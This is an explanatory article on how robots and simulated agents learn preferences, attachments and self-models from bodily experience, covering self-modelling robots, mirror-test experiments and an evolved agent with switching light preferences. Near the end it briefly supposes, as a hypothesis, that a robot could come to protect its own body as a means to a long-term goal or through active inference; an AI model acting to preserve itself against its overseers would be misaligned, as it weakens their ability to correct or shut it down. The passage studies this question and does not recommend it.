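# How artificial agents learn preferences, attachments and a model of themselves from bodily experience

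## What counts as a learned preference, attachment or self-model

Some robots and simulated creatures come to favour one kind of object, stay close to a particular companion, or build a working model of their own body, although nobody programmed those results. Roboticists and neuroscientists have built such machines since the early 1990s to study how animals and infants develop and to make machines that can cope with places their designers never saw.

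Two hypothetical robots are in a room of coloured blocks. A programmer has given one of them a rule to drive towards anything red its camera picks up, so it approaches red blocks from the moment it is switched on. The other starts with no rule about colour. It has wheels, a camera, a gripper, and a circuit that registers a reward whenever the gripper closes on something that conducts electricity. In this room the red blocks happen to be metal and the blue ones plastic. After some weeks of driving about and gripping things, the second robot heads for red blocks as soon as they come into view.

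Someone who started watching only at that point could not tell the scripted robot from the trained one without repainting the blocks to swap their colours. After the swap, the scripted robot would keep driving to red indefinitely, while the trained robot would switch to blue after a run of unrewarded grips.

### How such an agent learns

The trained robot is an embodied agent, meaning a robot or simulated creature that has a body with a place in its world and uses that body to act in ways that change what it senses next. Chatbots run on physical computers, as *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out, but they have no spatially confined body through which to perceive and act in continuous time in a world they share with others.

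A body matters for learning because an embodied agent partly creates the data it learns from. The blog post *embedded neuromodulation* (2007) summarises an experiment in which Sporns and colleagues placed a small robot among scattered red objects and rewarded it for grabbing them. The robot's movements gradually pushed the objects into clusters, though neither the experimenters nor the program had arranged this. Rewards that had come at fairly regular intervals now came in bursts, which changed what the robot learned about when to expect more.

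Both this robot and the one with the coloured blocks learn by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Reward is simply the number that training works to increase. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent senses into what it does. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s, and after each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

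Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, b) is the estimate for the best action b available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount γ makes later reward count for less.

Suppose that α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and each encounter ends with a grip. At the first red block, the robot receives a reward of 0 for driving forward and 1 for gripping, so the estimate for gripping rises to 0.5. On the second encounter, driving forward leads to a situation already valued at 0.5, so the estimate for driving forward rises to 0.225, even though driving itself has never been rewarded. That estimate reaches 0.45 after the third encounter and eventually settles near 0.9, as value spreads back from the touch of the block to the sight of it. In the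 psychologists' terms that Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) use in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, the hard-wired reward for touch is primary, and the learned value of whatever predicts it is secondary.

The robot may also learn a forward model, which predicts what it will sense after a given action. If it turns left, for example, the red patch will slide to the right across the camera image. The robot can learn this without reward, because the gap between the predicted and actual image is enough to correct the model. A designer can, however, reward the robot whenever its forward model improves. This is a form of intrinsic motivation, in which reward is computed from the agent's own learning or prediction instead of an outside task. Such a robot might spend an hour with a wobbling block while it is getting better at predicting the wobble, then leave when it stops improving. Barto, Singh and Lewis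 argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that intrinsic and ordinary reward lie on a continuum.

### Definitions that behaviour can test

Here, a preference is a choice between options that is neither random nor fixed in advance, and that persists when the agent or its situation is disturbed. Each part of this definition needs a test, and animal researchers have already developed most of these tests.

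Randomness is the easiest explanation to rule out. In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) offered six rhesus macaques two bottles at a time, drawn from five liquids, and repeated every pairing with the bottles switched so that a habit of going left would not be mistaken for a preference. They also checked whether the choices formed a consistent order, and how the results changed when the threshold for a preference rose from 50% to 65%. An even split is harder to interpret. They cite mice that had strongly preferred almond milk in earlier tests but, in a T-shaped maze, alternated between the arms and barely drank. A robot that visits red and blue equally often may likewise be indifferent or may have a habit of alternating.

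An experimenter must test for a preference before training begins to show that it was not there from the start. In *Conditioned place avoidance using encapsulated calcium propionate as an appetite suppressant*, a study of young hens, each bird made four choices between coloured compartments before any conditioning, and choosing the same side or colour three times out of four counted as an existing bias. Robots allow a stronger check, because an engineer can copy the untrained controller into an identical body, give the copy a different history, and see whether it develops a different preference.

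Persistence separates a preference from a passing choice. *Preference index supported by motivation tests in Nile tilapia* describes an index based on a fish's whole history of choices, with recent choices given the most weight. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) similarly ties preferences to states that keep steering behaviour when something disturbs the system. One can test the block robot for this persistence by turning it round, dimming the lights or carrying it to another corner, and watching whether it returns to red. Its switch to blue after the repainting does not count as evidence against a preference, because the repainting changed what the robot could learn from experience.

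An attachment is a lasting preference for being near a particular individual or group, formed through exposure to it. Showing that the preference is for a particular individual or group is the difficult part. In *Dog's Discrimination of Human Selfish and Generous Attitudes*, dogs that had met a generous and a selfish person chose between them while both stood still and gave no food, and the two people swapped sides between tests. A clear choice would show a preference for one person. To call it an attachment, an experimenter would also need to show that the preference lasts and that exposure produced it. With robots, one could rear two identical machines beside different companions, then offer each machine both companions. If each machine goes to the companion it was reared with, the companions' looks cannot explain the choices.

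A self-model is the part of an agent's predictions that concerns its own body, abilities or state. The block robot has a small self-model if it predicts that running a certain motor will bring its gripper into the bottom of the picture. In *Building a robotic self*, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026) reduce the minimal self-model to two questions, "is this my body?" and "did I do it?" In their proposed test, the agent sees three arms on a screen, two of them fake, and a hammer appears over one. The agent senses the position of its limbs too imprecisely to tell which arm is its own. An agent with a usable self-model would raise a finger, see which arm on the screen moved, and pull back only if that arm was under the hammer.

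Self-models also differ in how much they cover. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) ranks systems on four levels. A system at the first level tracks only its task. A system at the second calibrates its own body, one at the third links episodes through a lasting identity, and one at the fourth keeps a summary of its own states and history. A robot that passed the hammer test would be at the second level.

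None of this requires the robot to feel anything. Psychologists often include experience in what they mean by "self". *Building and Understanding the Minimal Self*, for example, defines the minimal self as an immediate experience, made up of a sense of having caused an outcome and a sense that a body part is one's own. Butz and colleagues set experience aside and consider only the self's functions, so a robot could pass all their tests without settling whether it feels anything. *Aidification of the self* expresses doubt that selfhood and experience can be separated so neatly.

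### Emergent or programmed: a matter of degree

Darwin VII, a robot from the Neurosciences Institute in California, learned to sort what it saw without prior instruction, but it came with a good deal already in place, including a liking for one taste and an aversion to another. This is the builders' account, given in Edelman's *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (2007). Engadget's *The Darwin VII block tasting robot runs on 20,000 brain cells* (2005) described the robot as free of any pre-programmed instructions. Press reports tend to treat "it learned this by itself" and "somebody programmed it" as the only two possibilities.

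Designers of a learning agent always fix a body, a learning rule and a source of reward (or, for a self-model, of prediction error). The agent learns the rest from experience, and how much is left to learn varies. In *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model*, Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) laid a simulated humanoid on its back under a rotating mobile and had it wave its arms towards random targets. By waving, it learned which pixels in the camera image belonged to its own body. But the researchers had built in the distinction between self and world by giving the network a separate pathway for each and holding back the world pathway for the first 10,000 rounds of training.

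Even the reward does not have to be specified directly by a designer. Singh and colleagues placed simulated agents on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and scored them only on how often they were not hungry. A thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers ran an automated search through 3,240 possible reward functions. Every function that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalised thirst, although the score gave no credit for drinking. The search therefore produced the aversion to thirst, while each agent learned the route to the water during its own lifetime. The researchers still chose the score and the candidate reward functions.

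Machines with no reward and no learning are at the far end. *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour* (Kuniyoshi, 2019) describes a twelve-legged robot in which a simple chaotic function turned each leg's sensor reading into a motor command. Within seconds the legs began moving in a coordinated pattern and the robot walked. When it hit a wall, the pattern broke up for about two and a half seconds, then a new one formed and the robot walked in another direction. Nobody programmed that gait, but the robot did not learn it either, so emergent behaviour should be distinguished from learned behaviour.

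Four questions do more work than the label:

1. What did the designers fix?
2. What did experience settle?
3. How durable was the result?
4. What changes it, or stops it?

Darwin VII shows how they apply. Its builders fixed the camera, the gripper, a "taste" sense that measured how well a gripped block conducted electricity, and reflexes that made the robot approach after a good taste and withdraw after a bad one. They also painted stripes on the blocks that conducted well and blobs on the rest. The robot learned from experience which pattern went with which taste. After about ten encounters it responded to sight alone, and more than 90% of the time it gripped striped blocks and backed away from those with blobs. Its liking for stripes was therefore a learned preference, though it depended on a programmed liking for certain tastes.

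Edelman gives no figure for the durability of the learned preference. It could be changed, since the group also ran reversal experiments in which they swapped the good and bad tastes and the robot had to learn again. Unlearning the aversion to blobs is probably harder than unlearning the preference for stripes, because a robot that backs away from blobs has few chances to find that they now taste good, while one that keeps gripping stripes will soon find that they taste bad. The robot's simulated brain ran on a computer cluster that sent commands by radio, so cutting the link would halt the robot at once and leave the learned preference intact for the next session.

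### From insect robots to developmental robotics

Before the late 1980s, most AI programs planned by searching an internal description of the world. Rodney Brooks at MIT instead built insect-like robots in which many simple units each connected sensors directly to motors. As Kuniyoshi explains, the body these units shared coordinated them. In 1993 Brooks's group turned to Cog, a humanoid from the waist up. "Physical grounding is critical," he told MIT News. In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998) argue that human intelligence depends on development, social contact, a body and the combining of the senses, so a machine should have all four. Cog learned to direct its eyes to a target, then reused that learned map to learn to point, which made the harder skill easier to acquire. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought the project should have been a software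 simulation. Work on Cog had ended by 2003, and the robot is now in MIT's museum.

Developmental robotics, which took shape around 2000, made that kind of step-by-step growth its main subject. In 1950, Alan Turing had raised the idea of a machine that learns like a child. Researchers in developmental robotics study how a single robot can keep acquiring skills that its engineers did not specify, by exploring on its own and through contact with people. Direct links from sensor to motor had worked for insect-level behaviour, but Kuniyoshi doubts that they could ever scale up to thought or communication. His group simulated a human fetus with 390 muscles and a model cortex of 2.6 million neurons. The simulated fetus formed a map of its own body from the sensations of moving in a simulated womb. In *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self*, Hafner, Loviken and colleagues (2020) argued that the mechanisms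 by which robots develop motor and cognitive skills are also the foundation for an artificial self.

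## Robots that learn a model of their own body

Engineers usually write a robot's body model by hand. They enter the length of every link and the axis of every joint, and the control software uses these figures to calculate where the gripper will be. The figures become wrong as soon as a link bends or part of a leg comes off. A robot that learns its body model by moving could learn a new one after an accident, and researchers who build such robots often damage them on purpose to test this.

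### Sixteen movements and a broken leg

The best-known of these robots had four legs, eight motorised joints and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built it at Cornell University and reported on it in 2006. The software had no description of how the parts fitted together, and it worked one out in a loop:

1. The robot makes a movement, at random the first time, and records how its body tilts.
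2. The software builds 15 candidate self-models, each a physics simulation of a possible body, and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded tilts as well as they can.
3. It searches for a new movement on which the candidates disagree most about the resulting tilt.
4. The robot makes that movement, the result counts against the candidates that predicted it badly, and the loop returns to step 2.

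Suppose half the candidate models have a certain limb on the left of the body and half have it on the right. Both versions would fit the results of many movements about equally well. But swinging that limb might tip the body left in one version and right in the other, so a single trial would show which is correct. Bongard told Scientific American that the process is like natural selection, with the fitter models propagating and the others dying off.

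The loop ran for 16 movements. The software then tried out gaits on the most accurate model and kept the ones that carried the simulated body furthest forward. The physical robot could use these gaits without practice, and it moved by throwing its body forward, somewhat like an inchworm. Learning to walk by physical trial and error usually takes hundreds or thousands of attempts. This method replaced most of them with simulations, about 250,000 in each run.

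To test whether choosing the movements mattered, the group ran the procedure 30 times and compared it with two versions that used 16 random movements. The full procedure found the correct arrangement of body parts in 13 of its 30 runs, against 7 and 8 for the random versions. The robot could not compare a model with its real body, so it could only estimate accuracy from how closely its candidate models agreed. Agreement was only a loose guide to accuracy (the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.425). The researchers continued with the run whose models agreed most.

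The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The loop restarted from the existing model, and after 16 more movements its estimate of the shortened leg's length was off by an average of 2.2 centimetres from the true length of 9.7 centimetres. The error was about twice as large with random movements. The software used the revised model to design a new gait, and the robot hobbled forward.

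The designers supplied much of this before the robot first moved: the physics simulator, the number of body parts, the assumption that the parts lay in one plane, and the goal of moving forward. After the damage, they also locked the learned arrangement of the parts, so only the lengths could change. The robot could therefore learn that a leg had become shorter, but not that someone had reattached it elsewhere.

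### Learning a body from pictures

Later robots start with fewer assumptions and need far more data. They usually gather it by motor babbling, which means moving their joints through many positions, often at random, and recording what their sensors detect each time. *Exploration Behaviors, Body Representations, and Simulation Processes for the Development of Cognition* (2016) describes an early case in which Dearden and Demiris had a robot move its gripper at random in front of a camera. The robot learned a forward model of the gripper from the recordings.

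Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, did the same for the shape of a whole arm. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) used an arm with four joints and one ordinary camera a metre away, whereas earlier visual self-models had needed five carefully calibrated depth cameras. The arm moved through its range in steps of 9 degrees, and the camera took a picture each time the joints reached their commanded angles. The group kept 2,000 of the resulting 12,000 small images for testing.

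The network learns to answer a question about any point in space. Given the point's position and the arm's joint angles, it puts out a density, which is above zero if the arm fills that point, and a visibility, which reflects whether the camera can see it. To predict one pixel of the image, the software takes 64 points along the line of sight and adds up the products:

predicted pixel = Σ (density × visibility)

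Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted silhouette and the real one. The network gets no three-dimensional measurements of the arm, so it has to learn a solid shape that would produce the right outline in thousands of different poses. At first it often predicted black everywhere, because most of every picture was black. The group restarted the training when this happened, and for the first 200 rounds trained only on the middle of the image.

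The robot can use the finished model to simulate a movement before making it. To put the tip of the arm at a target, the software adjusts the joint angles in small steps until the tip's predicted position matches the target. The arm used this method to trace a spiral and to move around an obstacle whose position the researchers had entered. The researchers then replaced one link with a bent one. The camera images no longer matched the predicted silhouettes, which revealed the damage, and further training on images of the bent arm made the predictions match again. They tried this retraining with sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 new images.

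The abstract's claim that the method removes the need for "kinematic priors", meaning advance knowledge of how the joints move the body, is too strong. Hu and colleagues wrote the rotations of the first two joints into the model, so the network had to learn only the arm's shape and how the other two joints changed it. They also supplied the camera's position and optics, and painted the arm black and blue against a plain background so that a colour filter could isolate it.

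Babbling also becomes harder as joints are added. At 9-degree steps over half a turn, one joint has 21 positions and four joints have about 194,000 combinations. The same grid over 29 joints, the number in one humanoid discussed below, would have more than 10³⁸. *Exploration Behaviors, Body Representations, and Simulation Processes for the Development of Cognition* suggests exploring by aiming at goals, such as places for the hand to reach, instead of sampling joint angles blindly. The Cornell robot's search for informative movements had served a similar purpose.

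In *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026), a robot learns the axes its joints turn around, in a form that standard control methods can use. *BendGS* (2026) extends visual self-modelling to continuum robots, which bend along their length like a tentacle, so an engineer can't describe them as a fixed set of rigid links.

### A robot that stops when two copies disagree

A body model can predict exactly where a robot's arm will go without predicting whether the robot can stack a bowl. The robot in Technische Universität München's press release *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (23 November 2026) estimates whether it can do such a task. It runs on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. "If the robot isn't sure what to do, it simply stops," says Ralf Römer, who led the research with Angela Schoellig. A person then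 works through the unfamiliar movement with the robot, and the recording becomes new training data.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, explain where the measure of uncertainty comes from. They take one trained policy and train two copies of it further on the same data, shuffled differently for each. Where the data showed clearly what to do, the copies end up agreeing. Elsewhere they drift apart. A policy of this type starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step until they form a movement, and at each step the network puts out a direction in which to shift them. The uncertainty score compares the directions v₁ and v₂ from the two copies:

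uncertainty ≈ average over the steps of [s / (1 − s)] · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

Here s rises from 0 towards 1 as the movement takes shape, so disagreement late in the process counts for more. To set the alarm threshold, the group recorded the scores during 10 to 20 successful runs of each task. They did not need examples of failure, which are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect on a real robot.

Across simulated and real tasks, the alarm reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag. Guessing would score 50%, and the best rival method scored 64%. On the real robot, with fruit or a pan added to the background, the alarm scored 73%. The main gain was fewer false alarms. The alarm stayed silent on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for rival detectors that reacted to unfamiliar images. An unfamiliar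 pan on the table need not stop a robot from stacking bowls, so a good measure of ability has to ignore it. The alarm is still too inaccurate to be the only safeguard for someone standing next to the arm.

The same score also helps in choosing which demonstrations to give the robot. The robot had to place a bowl on a plate, stack bowls, and put a Lego brick in a drawer. After 150 demonstrations chosen this way, it succeeded 47% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the next-best way of choosing them. According to the press release, the method reduces the training needed by up to 20%.

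The group uses a separate method to teach robots new skills without losing old ones. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) freezes the existing network and attaches small modules, called adapters, which enlarge it by about 2% for each new task. It also trains a small network for each task to reproduce the internal signals typical of that task. When the robot is working, the network that best reproduces the current signals determines which adapter is active. Old skills last because later training cannot change the parts that hold them. Deleting one skill's adapter could also damage another skill, since a new task can reuse an adapter from an earlier one.

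The Munich system doesn't represent the shape of the robot's arm, but it still counts as a self-model in the sense used here because its disagreement score reflects the robot's own abilities. Tasks with more disagreement had lower success rates, with rank correlations between −0.44 and −0.71 depending on the policy. Like the 2006 Cornell robot, the system treats disagreement among several learned models as a sign of ignorance. The Cornell robot responded by picking the movement on which its models disagreed most, whereas the Munich robot stops.

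### Telling self from other by prediction

The Cornell and Columbia robots did not have to distinguish their own bodies from others. Hu and colleagues could treat everything that passed the colour filter as the robot, because nothing else moved in the picture. When a second body comes into view, the software must first identify which one to model.

*Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) surveys two approaches roboticists have tried for identifying a robot's body in its camera images. They treat the body either as whatever is always in view or as whatever moves on command. Natale and colleagues used the second approach when they had a robot wave its hand rhythmically and kept only the pixels that moved with the same period as the wrist joint.

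A forward model makes the second approach more general, because the robot can compare each image with the one it predicted from its command. The smaller the error, the more likely it is that the robot caused the change rather than something else. Hafner and colleagues describe a Nao, a small humanoid robot, that learned to predict which pixels its arm would cover after a motor command, so that its software could fade those pixels out of the image. Infants seem to make the same comparison by five months, when they can tell their own leg movements from another infant's if they see both.

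Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, put the idea to work in front of a mirror. Their robot, TIAGo, waved its hand left and right with random pauses while a camera followed the one thing that moved in the mirror. For each image the software updated a running total of evidence:

L ← L − ½ (error / σ)² + ln p + constant

The error is the distance between the predicted and observed positions of the hand, and σ is the usual size of that error. The quantity p is the probability that the motion in the image is of the kind that waving the arm produces. An error of one σ lowers the score by half a point, while an error of five σ lowers it by 12.5, which equals the effect of 25 one-σ errors. The robot therefore soon stops classing a body as its own if that body moves even slightly out of step with the predictions.

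When the robot first faced the mirror, its predictions were badly wrong because it had no model of where its hand would appear in the reflection. It learned one from about ten seconds of waving. Its prediction errors then shrank, and the evidence that the reflection was its own built up. In ten trials at each of ten positions, the robot classified the reflection as itself every time. It rejected a second robot that made the same movements at different moments and a person who tried to copy it. Lanillos and colleagues accept that the robot would mistake a perfectly synchronised double for itself.

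The robot had no information about mirrors, but its designers had already trained the classifier that gives p, using examples of what the camera registers when the arm waves. They had also arranged for only one thing to move in view, and they wrote the rule that gives the verdict "self" when the error is small. In front of the mirror, the robot learned only the link between its joint angles and a moving spot.

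#### A false hand

People make the mistake that such a rule predicts. In the rubber-hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen first reported in 1998, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand at the same time. The participant begins to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, and their sense of where their real hand is drifts towards it.

*Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection* (2018) reproduced the drift of the felt hand towards the false one in a robot, and compared it with human results at several distances between the two hands. On one existing account, the brain weighs two hypotheses, that there is one hand or that there are two, and the illusion sets in when the first becomes probable enough. That would make ownership all or nothing, but other experiments had found that the drift is continuous.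 The robot results support a simpler mechanism that blends the conflicting signals into one estimate. If the joint sensors place the hand at 0 centimetres, the camera places it at 15, and the joint sensors get four times the weight of the camera, the blended estimate is 3 centimetres. The felt position shifts without the system deciding whose hand is in view. The researchers chose the blending rule, so the experiment shows that blending is enough to produce drift, but not that human brains work this way. It also provides little evidence about ownership, because a position estimate can shift without the robot treating the false hand as its own in any other respect.

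#### A mark on the face

In the standard mirror test, an experimenter secretly puts a mark on the face of an infant or an animal and watches whether it uses the mirror to find and touch the mark. This requires more than matching its own movements to those in the mirror. Human infants pass at about 20 months.

Hoffmann and colleagues break the mirror test into three stages: identifying the reflection as oneself, noticing something new on the face, and reaching for it. Their Nao robot learned the second stage. A network learned from 800 pictures of the robot's reflection to predict how its face would look at a given head angle. When the team stuck a coloured note on the face, the system located it by finding where the actual image differed most unexpectedly from the predicted one. The system also had to learn how much each pixel normally varied, because otherwise the eyes and reflections of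 light stood out as much as the note.

In the first stage, the software assumed that the face in the mirror was the robot's. For the third stage, the team moved the robot's arm by hand to various places on its face and trained a second network to reproduce the joint angles for each place. A standard Nao then reached for the notes, as did one with different covers that had been retrained on its own appearance.

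This result differs most from the animal tests in what triggers the reach. Critics have objected to experiments that used rewards to train monkeys to touch the mark, arguing that the response should be spontaneous. A trained monkey may have learned to touch marks without treating the reflection as itself. The Nao reaches because its program links a detected novelty to an arm movement. Its success demonstrates a way to find the mark, and Hoffmann and colleagues say openly that they engineered the rest.

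#### Two identical bodies

The 2020 experiments either tracked a single hand or assumed which body was the robot's. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked with the whole body of a humanoid with 29 joints, in scenes that also contained a person or an identical robot. The software receives the robot's joint angles and two silhouettes, neither labelled as the robot.

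The network learns to use the robot's joint angles to score the current picture above pictures from other times. The angles should fit one of the two silhouettes in the current picture, but they will rarely fit a silhouette from another moment, when the robot was in a different pose. The network can do this well only by giving weight to the silhouette that changes along with the joints, because the other body's movements don't help match joint angles to pictures. It therefore develops a preference for the robot's own silhouette without anyone labeling it as correct.

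The network picked the robot's own body in 99.69% of test images with a person and in 99.50% of simulated images with an identical robot. The second result is stronger evidence of self-recognition, because a network could tell a robot from a person by appearance alone. General vision-language models did far worse given the same scene and joint angles. GPT-5.5 scored 43% on images with a person and 62% on images with the other robot, where guessing would score 50%. A robot may therefore be unable to find its own body in a picture even if its language model can describe that body fluently.

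The system then used the silhouettes it had picked to learn a three-dimensional body model much like that of Hu and colleagues. To test how much the body model depends on picking the right silhouettes, Chen and colleagues swapped some of them. Overlap between the predicted and the true body was 0.90 with the system's own choices, the same as with perfect ones. It fell to 0.87 when a tenth of the silhouettes were wrong and to 0.11 when half were. At modest error rates, the model began to include a faint second body around the other figure.

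The robot used its body model to bring its hand within 100 millimetres of a small lamp, close enough to switch it on, in 44 of 50 attempts. It reached the lamp through a hole in a board in 10 of 14 settings. It could also copy a person's poses, but only while a support held it up, because the model covers the body's shape but not its weight or balance.

The designers supplied a fixed outside camera at a known position and a ready-made program that separated the bodies from the background. They also guaranteed that one of the two silhouettes was always the robot. The network chooses the better match and, unlike TIAGo, cannot answer "neither". Chen and colleagues define the self as the visible body whose shape changes in agreement with the robot's internal state. By that definition, an identical robot moving in perfect step would be just as much the self, and this system too could not tell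 them apart.

### What a body model leaves out

In the hammer test that Butz and colleagues proposed, an agent has to find its own arm and then pull it back if a hammer threatens it. The robots above have the means to find the arm. To pull it back, they would also need a reason to prefer an arm that has not been hit, and the body model did not provide one in any of these experiments.

When the Cornell robot lost part of its leg, it found a new gait because its designers had programmed it to search for gaits that moved it forward. They could have used the same self-model to search for movements that made it fall. The concern for the robot's safety also came from its designers. In Machine Design's *Self-aware robot adapts to injury*, Bongard explains that the team limited the number of test movements because a damaged robot on another planet could harm itself further by flailing about. Likewise,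 the Columbia arm stopped pushing when a joint failed to reach its target within a second, because a programmed rule treated the delay as a collision. Its body model could predict that the arm would overlap an obstacle, but a separate planner had to rule such movements out.

The Cornell and Munich robots both detect disagreement among their models, but one seeks out uncertainty and the other stops when it encounters it, because their designers chose different responses. This also suggests that the disagreement signal does not by itself determine what a robot is motivated to do.

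Active inference, the approach behind TIAGo, poses a serious theoretical challenge to this separation of model and motive. It holds that perception and action both reduce prediction error. An agent can change its estimate to fit the world, or act so that the world fits its estimate. If a robot kept predicting an intact body, it might act to keep its body intact, and the model itself would then provide the motive. TIAGo's behavior hints at how this could work. When it saw another robot's hand or a person's hand moving, its own arm sometimes made similar movements, although nobody had programmed it to imitate. Moving along reduced the mismatch between what it predicted and what it saw.

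Minimising prediction error does not by itself favour an intact body. After damage, the Cornell and Columbia robots removed the error by revising their models, which then predicted a short leg or a bent link. For active inference to protect the body, a designer would have to make the prediction of an intact body hard to revise, which amounts to building in a preference for it. The roboticist Tony Prescott thinks a robot's self could be assembled from components of this kind, but a robot with a component that locates its body would still need another that makes it favour some bodily conditions over others.

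A robot could also come to protect its body as a means to another goal, without a rule telling it to. If it were rewarded for the distance it covers over a month, and its self-model could predict which movements would break its legs, planning for distance would lead it to avoid those movements. None of these experiments combined a long-term goal with a self-model that predicts damage. The Cornell robot planned short bursts of walking, and the body models learned from cameras predict where an arm will be but not what would break it.

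## A simulated agent that forms and changes its own preference

The body models of those robots gave them no reason to favour one bodily state over another. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, describe a simulated agent that has a preference without a separate component to supply it. The agent can drive to either of two lights. It keeps to one for dozens of trials, then switches to the other, and no variable in its program records which light it currently favours.

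They define a preference by the commitment behind a choice, which they measure by how well the choice withstands disturbance. That is close to the definition used here. They also required that the choice could change, because they wanted to find out what changes it.

### Two lights and two stable regions

The agent is a disc on an endless plane, with a motor on each side and separate sensors for lights of type A and type B. Ten simulated neurons, all connected to one another, control it. Four receive sensor input, two drive the motors and four are internal. Each neuron has a firing rate between 0 and 1.

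The connections between the agent's simulated neurons follow a rule based on homeostatic plasticity. Real neurons strengthen or weaken their inputs to keep their firing rates within bounds, as Turrigiano and colleagues observed in 1998. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (Santos, Husbands and Froese, 2010) links this to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's older idea that an adaptive system starts to reorganise itself when some vital quantity leaves its safe range, and stops once the quantity is back.

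In Iizuka and Di Paolo's network, each internal neuron has two safe ranges, from 0.15 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.85. The strength w of a connection changes by

Δw = η · z(sender) · p(z(receiver))

Here z is a firing rate and η is a fixed rate of change. The function p is zero when the receiving neuron's firing rate is inside either safe range, so its incoming connections don't change. Outside those ranges, p moves the firing rate towards the nearer one. If a neuron fires at 0.45, its incoming connections weaken until the rate drops to 0.4. If it fires at 0.55, they strengthen until the rate reaches 0.6. A small change that takes the rate across 0.5 can therefore change which range the neuron settles in.

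Nothing in this rule mentions lights. The experimenters labelled one range of each internal neuron "A" and the other "B", and left it to artificial evolution to make the labels mean something. A genetic algorithm bred 60 controllers at a time, keeping the best six of each generation and filling the other places with crosses and mutated copies. Each trial had a target light and a score:

score = (distance closed + time spent near the light) × stability

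A neuron's stability score at each moment was 1 in the range labelled for the target light, 0 in the range labelled for the other light, and 0.5 anywhere else. To score well, a controller had to drive to light A with its neurons in their A ranges and to light B with its neurons in their B ranges. When both lights were on, one flickered and the controller had to go to the steady one.

When the agent favours A, driving to A produces sensor readings that keep its neurons in their A ranges. While they stay there, the connections do not change, so the agent drives to A again. This loop sustains the preference, but it can be disturbed. A light that appears at an awkward angle can push a neuron out of its range, which slightly changes the neuron's incoming connections. Usually the neuron returns to its range. Occasionally, the changes add up until the neurons settle in their B ranges, which evolution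 has linked to driving towards B. The agent then favours B, and a similar loop sustains the new preference.

### How long the choice lasted

After evolution, Iizuka and Di Paolo removed the flicker and gave one agent 100 pairs of steady lights, so nothing indicated which light was the right one. The agent went to one of the lights every time and changed its choice only four times. It favoured B for about the first 25 pairs and then A for about 35. It probably switched more often in this run than in most, since the average was 1.16 switches per 100 pairs, counting a preference only after more than three consecutive visits to the same light.

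They then froze the connections at two different points in the same run. When they froze them after the 20th pair, the agent kept choosing B until the end, and when they froze them after the 50th, it kept choosing A. The switches in this run therefore depended on the connections being able to change.

Freezing a network's connections will not always freeze its behaviour. Santos and colleagues evolved a three-neuron agent and swapped its left and right light sensors every 250 seconds. At first the swap left it turning on the spot. After many swaps, its connections had changed so that it could reach the light with the sensors in either arrangement. It then switched between two patterns of activity without any neuron leaving its safe range. The sensor swap triggered each switch, so this was not a change of preference.

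#### Moving and removing the lights

At the 50th pair, the agent needed about 750 time steps to reach light A. If the experimenters swapped the two lights early in the approach, the agent turned and followed A to its new position. If they swapped them after step 350, B was now close to the agent, and the agent stayed with B. The experimenters recorded only the agent's position at step 800 of that trial, so the result doesn't show that the new choice lasted.

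The best evidence of a preference comes from a harsher test, in which the experimenters removed light A and left light B in place. The agent had evolved to approach whichever single light was present, so it should have gone to B. For most of the times at which they removed A, it did not, and in several cases it kept searching for A. It must have been able to sense B, because it found A when A was in the same position and equally bright. Iizuka and Di Paolo compare this with babies of 7 to 12 months, who look for a toy where they found it before, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. A related model with the same two-range mechanism reproduced that error.

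#### Open and committed periods

The surroundings also affected how long a preference lasted. The average number of switches fell from 1.16 to 0.25 when each new pair of lights appeared at the same angles to the agent's body, and to 0.039 over an equally long period when the lights never moved. Some switches still occurred with the lights fixed, so they are "spontaneous", but only in the sense that they need no new event in the surroundings. The agent's movements still change what its sensors pick up, and Iizuka and Di Paolo decline to classify switches as internal or external because every movement depends on both internal and external factors.

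They ask instead how easily the surroundings could have changed the choice. They restarted the agent from its state at several points in the 100-pair run, testing each state with the lights at many different angles. The agent went to B at almost every angle when restarted from the 20th pair, and nearly always to A when restarted from the 50th. When it was restarted from the 25th or the 95th, its choice depended on the angles. They call the agent committed at the 20th and 50th pairs and open at the 25th and 95th.

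For a while after it switched to A, the agent went to A trial after trial, but it would have gone to B about half the time if the lights had been placed differently. Someone watching the original run could not have seen this.

These results come from one successful agent. Controllers that tied each light to its own range were hard to evolve, and Iizuka and Di Paolo had not yet compared their controller with networks whose connections cannot change. The experiment shows that such a preference is possible, but not how common it would be.

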